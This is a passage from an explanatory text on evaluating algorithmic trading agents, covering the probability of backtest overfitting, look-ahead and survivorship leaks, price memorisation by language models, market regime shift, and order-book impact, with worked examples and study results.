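The best of 100 worthless strategies would reach 1.5 in only about 4% of such searches, so a deflated ratio of 0.79 does not mean a 21% chance of luck. Nor does it mean a 79% chance that the strategy is skilful. The test is strict because it adds the full error of a single estimate to the expected best. It is also hard for outsiders to apply, because the calculation needs the history of the search and details of the returns. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* notes that the tables of average results in the papers it reviews lack both.

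### The probability of backtest overfitting

A second test asks whether picking the best backtest works at all. If it does, the winner on one part of the record should also do well on the rest. The researchers behind *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* developed the procedure, and *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) applies it to trading strategies that language models discovered, using 16 blocks:

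1. Put the returns of all trials, including the failures, into a table with one row per day and one column per trial.
2. Cut the rows into 16 equal blocks in date order.
3. Choose eight blocks for selection and keep the other eight for checking. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. Find the trial with the best score in the selection half.
5. Rank all *N* trials in the checking half from worst to best, and divide the winner's rank by *N* + 1. Call the result ω.
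6. Calculate λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative if the winner ended up below the median.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every choice of blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices for which λ is zero or less.

With 50 trials, a winner that ranks tenth from the bottom in the checking half has an ω of 0.196 and a λ of −1.41. If no trial is better than any other, the winner's rank in the checking half is random and the probability is around 50%. A low probability means that the same trials tend to win in both halves.

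The probability only reflects how the trials compare with one another. It is close to zero if every trial loses money but one always loses least, and around 50% if all are equally profitable. Both halves of the data also come from the same stretch of history, so the test does not account for later changes in the market. It cannot detect leakage either, because an agent with access to tomorrow's price will outperform the others in every block.

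### Ten cryptocurrencies in 2022

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used this test to screen reinforcement-learning agents. The agents traded ten cryptocurrencies on five-minute prices, with a fee of 0.3% per trade. The training period ran from 2 February to 30 April 2022. The crypto market crashed twice during the test period, which ran from 1 May to 27 June.

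For each algorithm, the researchers randomly drew 50 of the 2,700 possible combinations of settings. They chose 50 because, if 5% of the combinations are good, 50 random draws have a more than 90% chance of including at least one good one. They divided the 87 training days into five groups, then trained on three groups and validated on the other two, using all ten possible splits. For each combination of settings, the validation returns averaged over the ten splits formed one column of the table. The researchers then cut the table into 14 blocks, calculated the probability of overfitting, and rejected an agent if that probability was 10% or more.

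They compared this method with two common ones, both using PPO. Walk-forward validation trains on one period and validates on the next. K-fold validation splits the data into groups, here five, and holds out each in turn.

| | Probability of overfitting | Return in test period |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, K-fold | 7.9% | −55.5% |
| PPO, ten splits | 8.0% | −35.0% |
| TD3, ten splits | 9.6% | −59.1% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | −49.4% |
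| SAC, ten splits | 21.3% | −59.5% |
| Equal weight | – | −47.8% |
| Market index | – | −50.8% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents had higher returns. PPO with ten splits lost much less than the other agents, but the remaining results fit the conclusion poorly. The agent with the lowest probability of overfitting lost more than the equal-weight portfolio. TD3 passed the overfitting test but lost 59%, more than the 49% lost by the walk-forward agent, which failed it. Across the five agents, the rank correlation between a low probability of overfitting and a high return is 0.5, and a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

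The study itself also leaks test data into its trading rule. The agents sold everything whenever an index of crypto volatility rose above 90.1, which the researchers chose because it was the index's average during the two crashes in the test period. Nobody could have known that value on 1 May. The rule may explain part of PPO's lead over the equal-weight portfolio, which had no such exit. The averaging step also mixes dates, so prices from the same days can enter both the selection half and the checking half. This makes the trials look more consistent than they are.

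The study therefore shows how to run the test on reinforcement-learning agents, but a single 58-day trial cannot show that passing the test leads to better trading.

### How a validation period wears out

A validation period becomes a worse substitute for new data as a developer keeps using it to choose between agents. Suppose a developer tests 20 independent variations of a worthless agent on a single validation year and keeps the one that scores best. By the formula above, the winner's Sharpe ratio will average about 1.9 on that year and 0 on a new one, even though the network never trained on the validation year.

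A developer who chooses between agents by their validation scores in effect acts as part of the training algorithm, with the score as the reward. The same is true of using the score to choose when to stop training, as in the study by Lin and colleagues. This is a legitimate use of validation data, but the winning score is no longer a fair estimate of future performance. A test score also stops being a fair estimate once a developer looks at it, changes the reward formula and tests again on the same period. Gort and colleagues call this back-and-forth a common reason for backtest overfitting.

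Researchers can also collectively overfit to a historical period. If hundreds of groups test on the same years and publish only their successes, the methods that become popular will be those that happened to suit those years.

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compares the backtests of strategies used in investment products with their live performance after launch, when the data is new, and finds a sharp drop within months. The drop over twelve months is larger than sampling noise can explain (p < 0.001). The paper attributes it mainly to unusually extreme market conditions and secondarily to crowding (too many similar strategies launched at once), so selection by developers is probably not the whole cause.

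### Lists of survivors

The simplest leak of future information comes from the list of stocks. Developers often test on the past prices of an index's current members, although nobody could have known years ago which companies would be in the index today.

*Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) measured this bias in an Indian index, the NIFTY Smallcap 250. Over nine years, a backtest on the index's current 252 members showed a yearly return of 26.17% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.16. It left out the 1,185 other companies that had belonged to the index during that time, 82.5% of the total, and overstated performance by 23.3%. Some of the missing companies had gone bankrupt, but others had grown too large for a small-company index.

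Testing on today's largest companies biases a backtest toward past winners. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested agents on 56 of today's largest US companies. An equal investment in each of these stocks gained 40.1% in 2020, while an S&P 500 index fund gained 17.2%. An agent that picked stocks from the list at random would have appeared to beat the market by a wide margin.

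Comparing an agent with buy-and-hold in the same surviving stocks removes most of the survivorship advantage from the comparison, but the agent has still trained on biased data. Nearly every stock in that data that fell sharply later recovered, because the stocks that never recovered are missing. The agent can therefore learn that buying after a crash is safe.

### Inputs and prices from the future

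Leaks can also enter through the agent's inputs. A common way to smooth prices is to average each day's price with those of the days before and after it. A five-day average centred on Wednesday includes Thursday and Friday. If the prices from Monday to Wednesday are 98, 99 and 100 and the centred average is 101, the next two prices must add up to 208. An agent that receives this average on Wednesday can use it to predict that the price is about to rise.

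Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured how much damage such mistakes do. They started from a correct backtest, in which a model uses information up to one day's close and buys at the next day's open. Then they introduced one mistake at a time and left everything else unchanged. The models forecast returns and buy the top tenth of stocks, so they are not reinforcement-learning agents, but a replay simulator can contain the same mistakes. The tests cover 2016 to 2024. These are the Sharpe ratios for US stocks with forecasts five days ahead, after costs of 0.05%, and the amount each mistake added:

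| | Correct backtest | Centred averages | Buying at the same day's open | Normalising with the whole record | Buying at the same day's close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | 0.49 | 0.00 | +5.41 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Ridge regression | 0.68 | +19.43 | +21.65 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| LSTM network | 0.25 | +4.67 | +4.26 | +0.01 | +0.21 |
| Transformer | −0.20 | +9.19 | +6.09 | +0.38 | +0.41 |

The third column comes from a backtest in which the model uses a day's high, low, close and volume but buys at that day's opening price, before any of these were known. Even the momentum rule, which just buys the stocks that have risen most over 20 days, appears to perform very well in this backtest, because stocks that rose during the day are more likely to be picked. Centred averages do not affect this rule because it does not use them.

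Assuming that the model can buy at the same close it has just observed did little harm here. The minimal simulator in *AlphaZeroBeta* makes the same assumption. But the models in this test hold stocks for 5 or 20 days, and an agent that trades every day would depend more on the exact price.

Normalising means rescaling inputs to a common range, for example by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. Using the whole record for this added almost nothing in most cases, because it changes every day's numbers in the same way. This may not hold for an agent that trades one stock and sees its price level. If a developer scales that price so that its highest value in the whole record is 1, the agent can infer from an input close to 1 that the price has almost reached its peak.

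Most developers would look for a mistake if they saw a Sharpe ratio of 20, because it is so implausible. A leak that raises the ratio from 0.3 to 1 is more dangerous because they could mistake the result for success.

### Overlapping windows

Splitting data by date does not fully separate training from validation, because each day's numbers usually depend on other days. Suppose a developer validates on days 401 to 500 of a 1,000-day record and trains on the rest. Each state contains the last 20 days of prices, and each training target is the return over the next five days.

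The target for day 398 depends on prices up to day 403, which is in the validation period. Purging removes days 396 to 400 from the training set because their targets all depend on validation prices. The states for days 501 to 519 also contain validation prices, so the developer leaves another gap, called an embargo, after the validation period. The embargo is often longer than the overlap because markets can take time to react to events.

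In a replay simulator, the developer can avoid the first overlap by ending each training episode before the validation period starts, because the agent then never receives a reward that depends on later prices. The second overlap arises only if the developer trains on data from after the validation period, as Gort and colleagues do in their ten splits. They criticise K-fold validation for this kind of leakage, but the steps they list for their own method include neither purging nor an embargo.

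Many studies do not report even basic precautions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 tests of trading agents built on language models and found that 50 reported splitting the data chronologically, 48 reported controlling for survivorship, and 47 reported trading costs. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) found that none of the eight systems it checked met more than two of five standards: testing after the model's training data ends, historical stock lists, several test periods, trading costs, and varied market conditions. One system, FinMem, had reported a 23% gain on Microsoft shares, but the FINSABER researchers found a 22% loss when they retested it with trading costs and a slightly different test period.

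### Models trained on the outcome

Trading agents built on large language models have a data leak that splitting the price record into training and test periods cannot fix. A language model learns from text written up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and that text includes news and commentary on how prices moved. If the cutoff is in 2023, a backtest on 2021 covers a period that the training text already describes. The same problem affects reinforcement-learning agents that take a language model's stock recommendations as inputs.

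The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that trading agents built on language models lose 51 to 62% of their Sharpe ratio after the model's training cutoff. That range comes from a single experiment in *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which ran five published trading systems on GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023. The systems traded Nasdaq-100 stocks from April to September 2021 and again from July to December 2024. The market gained about the same in both periods (13.79% and 13.35%), but the systems' Sharpe ratios were 51.48 to 62.23% lower in the second, and their total returns were 50 to 72% lower.

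Leakage would produce such a drop, but so could chance. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and the difference between two such ratios has a standard error of about 2. A fall from 2 to 0.9 would be well within one standard error. The five systems' results also aren't independent, because the systems used the same model and traded the same stocks in the same two periods. The market gained equally in both periods, but picking stocks may still have been easier in one than in the other.

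The same study has more direct evidence that models remember prices. Li, Zeng and colleagues asked three models 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as a stock's closing price on a given day. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of news events. When they altered the news, prices and indicators that the trading systems received, between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This is consistent with memorisation, but a system that ignores most of its inputs would behave the same way.

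Other studies suggest that the size of the effect depends on the task. Ren and colleagues describe a model trained only on text from before each test year. A strategy based on it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for strategies based on two models without that restriction, so at least 54 to 62% of the apparent skill was genuine.

Simple remedies work poorly. According to the studies that Ren and colleagues review, telling a model to ignore later events does not stop it from recalling them, and models can work out hidden company names and dates from small clues. Testing only on data from after the model's stated knowledge cutoff is safer. For models released in 2026, knowledge ended three to six months before the date the vendor gave, but an error in this direction is harmless because it only makes the test period start later than necessary.

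### A benchmark without later news

In a November 2026 study, Wang tries to close each of these leaks. The benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, a language model receives prices, indicators and news for the 56 stocks and can place orders. The simulator fills them at the next day's open and includes trading costs. Each period runs once with real names and once "blind", with names, dates and price levels disguised.

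Many datasets label headlines only by date, so a backtest can use an announcement made at 16:05 to trade at the 16:00 closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad. When headlines were matched by date and trades ran from one close to the next, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When each headline appeared only after its publication and trades began at the next open, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. Headlines published after the close accounted for most of the difference.

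The 91 runs used six small and mid-size models, so the results may not hold for the strongest models. The table shows average returns in the blind runs for three of the six, along with some benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only one blind run per period.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |
| All 56 stocks, equal weight | 40.1% | −12.4% | 11.4% |
| Trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |
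| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |

The models lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they held a lot of cash. To separate such effects from skill, Wang calculated each run's alpha, the return left after accounting for market exposure and three investment styles. None of the 91 alphas differed significantly from zero, but each had a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year, so a single run could hardly have produced a significant result. The average over all runs, which is better evidence, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the models probably had little skill, if any.

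Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, where chance would give 50. Changing only the random seed moved a model's return by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A developer who ran each model once would therefore often pick the wrong one as the best.

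GPT-5.6 Luna did remember how stocks moved in 2022. Its guesses about individual stocks, made without any data, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its cutoff. But its forecasts were no better when it was given the real names. Across all models, runs with real names earned only 1.3 percentage points more than runs with hidden names, and they also took more market risk. This is evidence against the idea that memory explains half of such traders' performance in general, though different prompts or trading systems might rely more on memory.

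A check for leaks in a backtest can miss some. The benchmark's check replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replays the run. If any of the model's inputs up to that day change, later information has leaked into them. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check. At first it missed 12, all in the 2026 runs, because the chosen days fell between the model's decision days. After the chosen days were moved to decision days, the check caught all 48.

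Language models now also write backtests for other people, and they make many of the same mistakes. In *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents found data on the web and built backtests for a simulated investor. The agents delivered the strategy the investor wanted in 25 of 120 sessions. Of those 25 backtests, 15 used no data from after the permitted date, and 14 of the 15 also avoided look-ahead in the test itself. None came with a list of trades that reproduced its reported returns.

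## What happens when the market changes after training?

Even if a backtest has no data leaks and the agent wasn't chosen because it did well by chance, the results can still mislead, because the market may change after the data ends. This change, called distribution shift, can take two forms.

In a shift of mix, some market situations become more common and others rarer, but each still tends to lead to the same outcomes. Suppose a strategy earns 0.05% on calm days and loses 0.3% on turbulent ones. If 1% of the training days were turbulent, it gained an average of about 0.047% a day in training. If 20% of later days are turbulent, it loses an average of 0.02% a day. An agent could have learned from the training data to avoid this loss by holding cash on turbulent days. But those days were so rare that doing so would have added only 0.003 percentage points a day to its training score.

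After training, a market can change so that the same situation leads to different outcomes. The best action in the old data may then be the worst in the new, and training on more old data would only reinforce the mistake. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. They use the term covariate shift when the mix of situations changes but the relation between situations and outcomes stays the same.

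### A pattern that changes sign

Autocorrelation is the correlation between one day's return and the next day's. Suppose a stock's daily returns have an autocorrelation of −0.1, a volatility of 1% and an average of zero. After a rise of 1%, the expected return for the next day is −0.1%. If returns are normally distributed, daily moves average about 0.8% in size, whether up or down. A trader who always bets against the previous day's move therefore earns an average of 0.1 × 0.8%, or about 8 basis points a day before costs, which gives a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.3.

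If the autocorrelation changes to +0.1, the same trader loses 8 basis points a day. The stock's average return and volatility can stay the same, so neither would reveal the change. The trader also pays trading costs in both cases. The trader reverses the position on slightly more than half of all days, and each reversal trades twice the value of the portfolio. If each trade costs 0.1% of the amount traded, the total is about 11 basis points a day, which is more than the trader earned from the pattern.

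In *Indexing and stock market serial dependence around the world*, Baltussen, van Bekkum and Da (2019) studied 20 major stock indices in 15 countries. Many earlier studies had found positive correlation between successive index returns until the 1990s, but since the 2000s it has been negative. Baltussen and colleagues link the change to the growing popularity of index funds and other index products. An agent trained on the earlier decades could have learned to buy after a rise and sell after a fall, and would then have lost money once the correlation turned negative.

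### Why markets change

Markets change partly because recessions, inflation and changes in interest rates alter how stocks behave, but similar conditions tend to return. If the training data includes several recessions, another one only changes how often the agent meets conditions it has already trained on.

Other changes do not reverse. Hoque and colleagues name regulation, new technology and the changing behaviour of market participants. Competition between traders is especially important because it changes the patterns that an agent learns. If many traders know that a stock tends to fall after a rise, they sell as soon as it rises. Their selling makes the price fall sooner and leaves less profit for anyone who trades later.

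In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) used publication dates to separate this effect from statistical luck. They collected 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict which stocks would do best, such as company size or recent returns. For most variables, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest.

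A pattern that was only luck should disappear as soon as the original study's data ends, before other investors can read about it, while a genuine pattern should weaken once they do. The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month in the original samples. Its return was 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, which were 56 months apart on average, and 58% lower after publication.

The 26% is an upper limit on statistical bias, because some traders will have heard of the findings before publication. The other 32 percentage points are a lower limit on the effect of trading by people who had learned of the pattern. Returns after publication were lower for stocks that were cheap to trade, as one would expect if traders were competing to exploit the pattern. Trading volume in the affected stocks also rose.

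Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, attribute even less of the decline to luck. Returns on portfolios built from their 207 predictors were about 25% lower three years after the original sample, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. The portfolios' monthly returns are almost unrelated to those of earlier months, so a decline caused by luck should appear within months rather than build over a decade. From the strength of the original results, they estimate that luck accounts for about 12 points of the 50% decline and a real fall in expected returns for the other 38.

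Competition may not have caused all of that fall. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) examined 72 such patterns, whose Sharpe ratios roughly halved after publication. The publication date was the main predictor of how much a pattern weakened, and variables related to competition added little. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) examined 36 predictors that their discoverers had explained as rewards for taking risk. Such rewards should survive publication, since investors would still want payment for the risk. However, these returns fell by 71% after the original sample periods, compared with 42% for all predictors, a difference that was only marginally significant.

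Trading agents probably have more statistical bias than these predictors. Chen and Zimmermann note that research on predicting the whole market's return seems to have a much larger bias, though they base this on only two large reviews. An agent that decides when to own an index also has to predict the market's return, and its developer may have tried hundreds of versions.

### Bitcoin agents chosen in a boom

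Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, trained agents to bet each day on a rise or fall in Bitcoin's price, or to stay out of the market. The training data ended in 2022. For each of four algorithms, they tried 180 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best from January 2023 to August 2024, when Bitcoin rose 289%. The test ran from August 2025 to April 2026, when Bitcoin fell 34%.

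| | Validation: Sharpe ratio | Validation: return | Test: Sharpe ratio | Test: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 1.95 | 289% | −0.87 | −34% |
| DQN | 2.11 | 277% | −0.55 | −23% |
| DDPG | 1.87 | 260% | 0.23 | 2% |
| PPO | 1.58 | 190% | −0.85 | −34% |
| Policy gradient | 1.43 | 109% | −0.33 | −15% |

DQN had the best validation score, so Neagu and colleagues entered it in a live competition. Its Sharpe ratio then fell by 2.66, which they attribute to the change from a rising to a falling market. But buy-and-hold's ratio fell more, by 2.82. All four agents went from earning less than buy-and-hold in validation to earning at least slightly more in the test.

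The agents had trained on falling markets, including a fall of 83% in 2018 and one of 64% in 2022. Only the validation period, which the researchers used to choose which agents to keep, lacked a long decline. This is a shift in the mix of market conditions, and validating on several periods, including bad ones, would have partly remedied it.

PPO also shows signs of overfitting. It gained 256,989% on the training data, where buy-and-hold gained 3,518%, but it was already behind buy-and-hold in validation. The market was still rising then, so the later fall cannot explain why PPO lost its advantage. The ranking of the agents in the test is unreliable, because an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over 256 days has a standard error of about 1.

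### News features in a tariff shock

Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, asked whether an agent can fail even though its inputs still predict returns. A language model rated each day's news about a stock on four scales, including how positive and how important it was. A PPO agent trained on data from 2023 and 2024 used these ratings to trade 21 securities. Yang tested it on the first half of 2025, when new tariffs disrupted the market, and on the calmer second half. The table gives average Sharpe ratios over five random seeds.

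| Inputs added to prices | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.809 |
| News ratings | −0.411 | 1.001 |
| Economic indicators | −0.007 | 1.099 |
| Both | −0.267 | 1.038 |

The ratings may have stopped predicting returns during the shock. This would explain the agent's failure more simply than Yang's conclusion that the ratings carried real information the agent could not use. The evidence that they remained predictive is weak, because the main analysis of the ratings covers the training years. Yang also chose the language model's instructions by how well its ratings predicted returns in January 2025, and in February the ratings already predicted returns in slightly the wrong direction.

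Even the harm from the ratings is uncertain, because none of the reported differences from the agent without added inputs was statistically significant. That agent had a Sharpe ratio of 1.156 in the first half of 2025 with one random seed, but its average over five seeds was 0.010. Changing the seed could therefore matter more than adding the news. In the second half of the year, a fund tracking the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.756, higher than that of every version of the agent.

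### Market makers facing one-sided orders

A market maker earns the difference between its buying and selling prices, and its holdings stay near zero if buyers and sellers arrive equally often. If 70% of orders are purchases, it sells more shares than it buys and must later buy back the shortfall at a higher price.

Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, trained a market-making agent in a simulated market where purchases and sales were equally likely. They then changed the simulation so that the share of purchases moved to a new value between 20% and 80% about every 60 orders. The agent's average profit turned into an average loss 39% as large, and the agent repeatedly hit its limit of eight units held or owed.

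Both tests used new simulated episodes, so neither a short record nor overfitting can explain the drop. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the market shift better than a test on real prices could.

A second agent, trained in the changing market, earned 37. Training had made runs of purchases familiar to it, along with many other situations, so a change in the market affected how often it met each situation rather than what tended to follow. Moret and Lillo also gave it a running estimate of whether buyers or sellers dominated, and a measure of which of its own offers was more likely to be taken next. They tested the new training and the new inputs together, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

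Such training protects mainly against changes that the developer included. The second agent's profit fell by 6% when the periods of one-sided orders varied more in length, and by 16% when those periods also tended to continue in the same direction. More training on the scenarios in which the agent did worst raised profit by 14% and 17% in these two tests, but both tests came from the family of scenarios used for that training. The simulated traders also never react strategically to the agent.

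### Electricity traders in other price zones

A study of electricity storage tested an agent on real prices over a longer period. In *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet (2026) trained a version of DQN to run a simulated hydroelectric dam. Each hour, the agent buys power to pump water uphill, releases water to generate power for sale, or waits. The researchers trained it on Belgian prices from 2007 to 2009 and used prices from 2010 and 2011 to choose which version to keep. Without retraining it, they then tested it on Belgian prices from 2012 to 2025 and in 39 other European price zones, each with its own electricity price.

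After the training years, the standard deviation of prices rose from 40 to 72 euros per megawatt-hour, and the lowest price fell from 0.01 to −500 euros. When the price is negative, the dam is paid to take power.

Klicks and colleagues changed only what the agent could observe. Absolute inputs give the price level, the hour and the day of the week. Relative inputs mainly compare the current price with recent ones, and forecasts estimate prices for the next 24 hours. The table shows profit as a percentage of what a trader who knew all future prices could have earned. The fixed rule pumps when the price is low compared with the past 34 hours and releases when the price is relatively high.

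| Inputs | Training | Validation | Belgium, 2012–2025 | Other zones, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 75.3 | 78.9 | 28.8 | 5.7 |
| Relative | 41.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Forecasts | 65.2 | 54.9 | 33.4 | 26.8 |
| Absolute and relative | 86.8 | 81.5 | 49.9 | 39.8 |
| All three | 89.4 | 85.3 | 55.6 | 47.5 |
| Fixed rule | 50.9 | 49.7 | 37.4 | 29.2 |

The agent with absolute inputs did slightly better in validation than in training, so it had not simply memorised the training prices. Its later collapse points to a shift in prices. A price of 60 euros is above average for 2007 to 2009 but would be cheap in a year when prices average 200 euros, and this agent has no input from which it could work out the difference.

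Relative inputs, the obvious remedy, did even worse on their own. One reason may be that they can hide the size of price swings. Pumping and generating lose energy, so the dam recovers only 72% of the power it buys and must sell at 1.39 times the purchase price to break even. Prices might swing between 95 and 105 euros in one market and between 50 and 150 in another. Measured in standard deviations from the recent average, the two look the same, but only the second offers a profit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the relative inputs also included the ratio of the price to its recent average, which distinguishes the two markets. The agent also did worse than the fixed rule in training, so it had failed to learn the task before the market changed.

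With all three kinds of input, the agent beat the fixed rule in about 38 of the 39 zones. Its share of the possible profit still fell from 85% in validation to 56% on later Belgian prices. In the northern Nordic zones, where prices vary little within a day, it earned at most 16% of the possible profit, and in some it lost money. Better inputs reduced the damage from shift but did not remove it. They also require a forecasting model, which can go out of date. The model's average error rose from 5.58 euros per megawatt-hour in validation to 15.22 in the Belgian test.

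### The price of a shorter memory

Klicks and colleagues suggest retraining on more recent years as a next step. Retraining on a rolling window, as in the tests by Go and colleagues, adds new data and discards the oldest. With a shorter window, the agent adapts faster but has less data to learn from.

To see the size of this trade-off, suppose the trader estimates the autocorrelation from the last *n* days and bets according to its sign. The estimate has a standard error of about 1/√n, so with a short window it often has the wrong sign.

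| Window | Chance of betting the wrong way | Average gain per day in a stable market |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 22% | 4.5 basis points |
| 250 days | 6% | 7.1 basis points |
| 1,000 days | 0.1% | 8.0 basis points |

For the first *n*/2 days after the true sign flips, the window contains more days from before the flip than after it, so the trader usually bets the wrong way. Over the next *n*/2 days, the trader recovers those losses on average. If the sign flips every *T* days, and *T* is at least *n*, the average daily gain is the figure in the table times (1 − n/T).

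With a flip every five years, the 250-day window earns 5.7 basis points a day, the 60-day window 4.3 and the 1,000-day window 1.6. The 60-day window beats the 250-day one only if flips come more often than about every 2.3 years, and the 1,000-day window is the best of the three only if flips are more than about 27 years apart. To choose a window well, a developer would need to know how often the market changes, but can hardly estimate that from a record with one or two changes.

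This trader estimates a single number, while a neural network must fit thousands of weights to the same window. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem in models that forecast returns. Complex models need long windows, which include outdated conditions, while simple ones can manage with short windows. The paper's method therefore chooses the model and the window together and adjusts both over time. On three decades of US industry portfolios, it improved a standard measure of forecast accuracy by 14% over methods that use a fixed window or a regime-switching model. The gains were large in recessions.

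There is less evidence on retrained trading agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* compares agents trained once with agents retrained before each part of a test covering 2019 and 2020. Each retraining used all earlier data, adding recent prices to the old ones. Retraining raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.82 to 0.99 for A2C and from 1.09 to 1.30 for PPO, but lowered it from 1.38 to 1.09 for DDPG. With two years of data, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.7, so the test cannot show whether retraining helps. Each retraining also begins from a new random starting point, which can change an agent's results considerably, as Yang's seeds did.

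### Recognising a new regime

Instead of retraining, a developer can keep several policies and switch between them when the market changes, but the change is hard to detect in time. When the autocorrelation flips, the trader's average result moves from +8 to −8 basis points a day, but daily results have a standard deviation of about 100 basis points. Even if the trader knew the date of the suspected change, it would take about 150 days for the new average to fall 1.96 standard errors below the old one. By then, the trader would have lost about 12%. Switching on weaker evidence would limit the loss but cause more false alarms, each of which would add trading costs.

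*Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (Asadi and Safabakhsh, 2026) describes a system meant to shorten the delay by searching further back in market history. The system keeps five reinforcement-learning agents and finds the three past market states most similar to the present one. A language model then reviews how each agent performed in the days after those states and picks which agent will trade.

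On stocks, the system returned 34% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.96, which Asadi and Safabakhsh compare with 26% and 0.74 for the "best fixed expert". But in their results for the separate agents, PPO returned 33% with a ratio of 0.96, and another agent returned 38% with 0.95. The system also roughly matched the best single agent in cryptocurrencies and foreign exchange. Matching the best agent would still be useful if nobody could have picked it in advance. However, each result comes from a single run. The method also needs a past state that resembles the present, so it offers little help with a change that has never happened before.

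### Telling shift from overfitting

Overfitting lowers an agent's score as soon as it leaves its training data, even if the market stays the same. Shift usually takes longer to lower the score, and its effect can grow with time. If an agent does well on the first unseen months and fails years later, like the dam agent with absolute inputs, it probably failed because the market changed. If the score drops at once, overfitting is more likely. The validation score slightly understates overfitting if the developer also used it to choose the agent.

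The dam's fixed rule, tested alongside the agent, provides a second check. It has only three settings, chosen on the training data, so it had little room to overfit. Its performance still fell by 12 points between validation and the later Belgian prices, which suggests that the market had become harder for it. The performance of the agent with absolute inputs fell by 50 points, so most of its loss came from what it had learned.

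Developers can also train a new agent on part of the later data and test it on the rest. If the new agent does well where the old one fails, the market still contains a pattern, but a different one. If both fail, the pattern may have disappeared or may never have existed. This check needs a lot of later data, which developers often lack.

These methods fail when the test is short or when the market changes just as the training data ends. McLean and Pontiff studied 97 predictors, but the time between the end of the sample and publication averaged under five years. Chen and Zimmermann calculate that the decline over that period alone is consistent with a statistical bias of anywhere from 0% to 46%. Testing a single agent for one year leaves far more uncertainty.

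Whether an agent overfitted or the market shifted can depend on the time scale. Suppose an agent trains on six years of rising prices, learns always to own stocks, and then meets a long decline. If rising and falling markets alternate within one lasting process, the agent overfitted to an unrepresentative sample of it. The market shifted if the decline began a new process. The six years of training data are equally consistent with both explanations.

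## What can a recorded market not show the agent?

A replay simulator leaves out how an agent's orders would have affected the price and other traders' behaviour, so the agent can fail even in a market that has not changed since training. The resulting simulator error (*C* − *D* in the breakdown of the generalisation gap) depends mainly on the size of the agent's orders, and can be negligible or larger than its whole profit.

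### A sale that uses up the order book

On most exchanges, limit orders wait in a limit order book until someone accepts them or the traders who placed them cancel them. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, the lowest offer to sell is the best ask, and the mid-price is halfway between them. A market order takes the offers at the best price first and, among offers at the same price, the oldest first.

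Suppose a stock's last price is $50.00, the best ask is $50.01, and these buyers are waiting:

| Bid price | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $49.99 | 1,000 |
| $49.98 | 1,500 |
| $49.97 | 2,000 |
| $49.96 | 3,000 |
| $49.95 | 4,000 |

An agent sells 5,000 shares with a market order. The order uses up the first three levels and takes 500 shares from the fourth. The agent receives $249,880, an average of $49.976 per share, which is $120 less than it would have received at $50.00 per share.

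A minute later the agent sells another 5,000. Other traders have noticed the first sale, and some buyers have cancelled their orders or lowered their prices. Suppose the best bid is now $49.96 and every level holds half as many shares as before. The second sale then brings an average of only $49.9355, or $322.50 less than at $50.00. The cost depends on how a simulator fills the orders:

| | First sale | Second sale | Total cost |
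|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator that fills everything at the last price | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Simulator that uses the recorded book | $120 | $120 | $240 |
| Market in which buyers withdraw | $120 | $322.50 | $442.50 |

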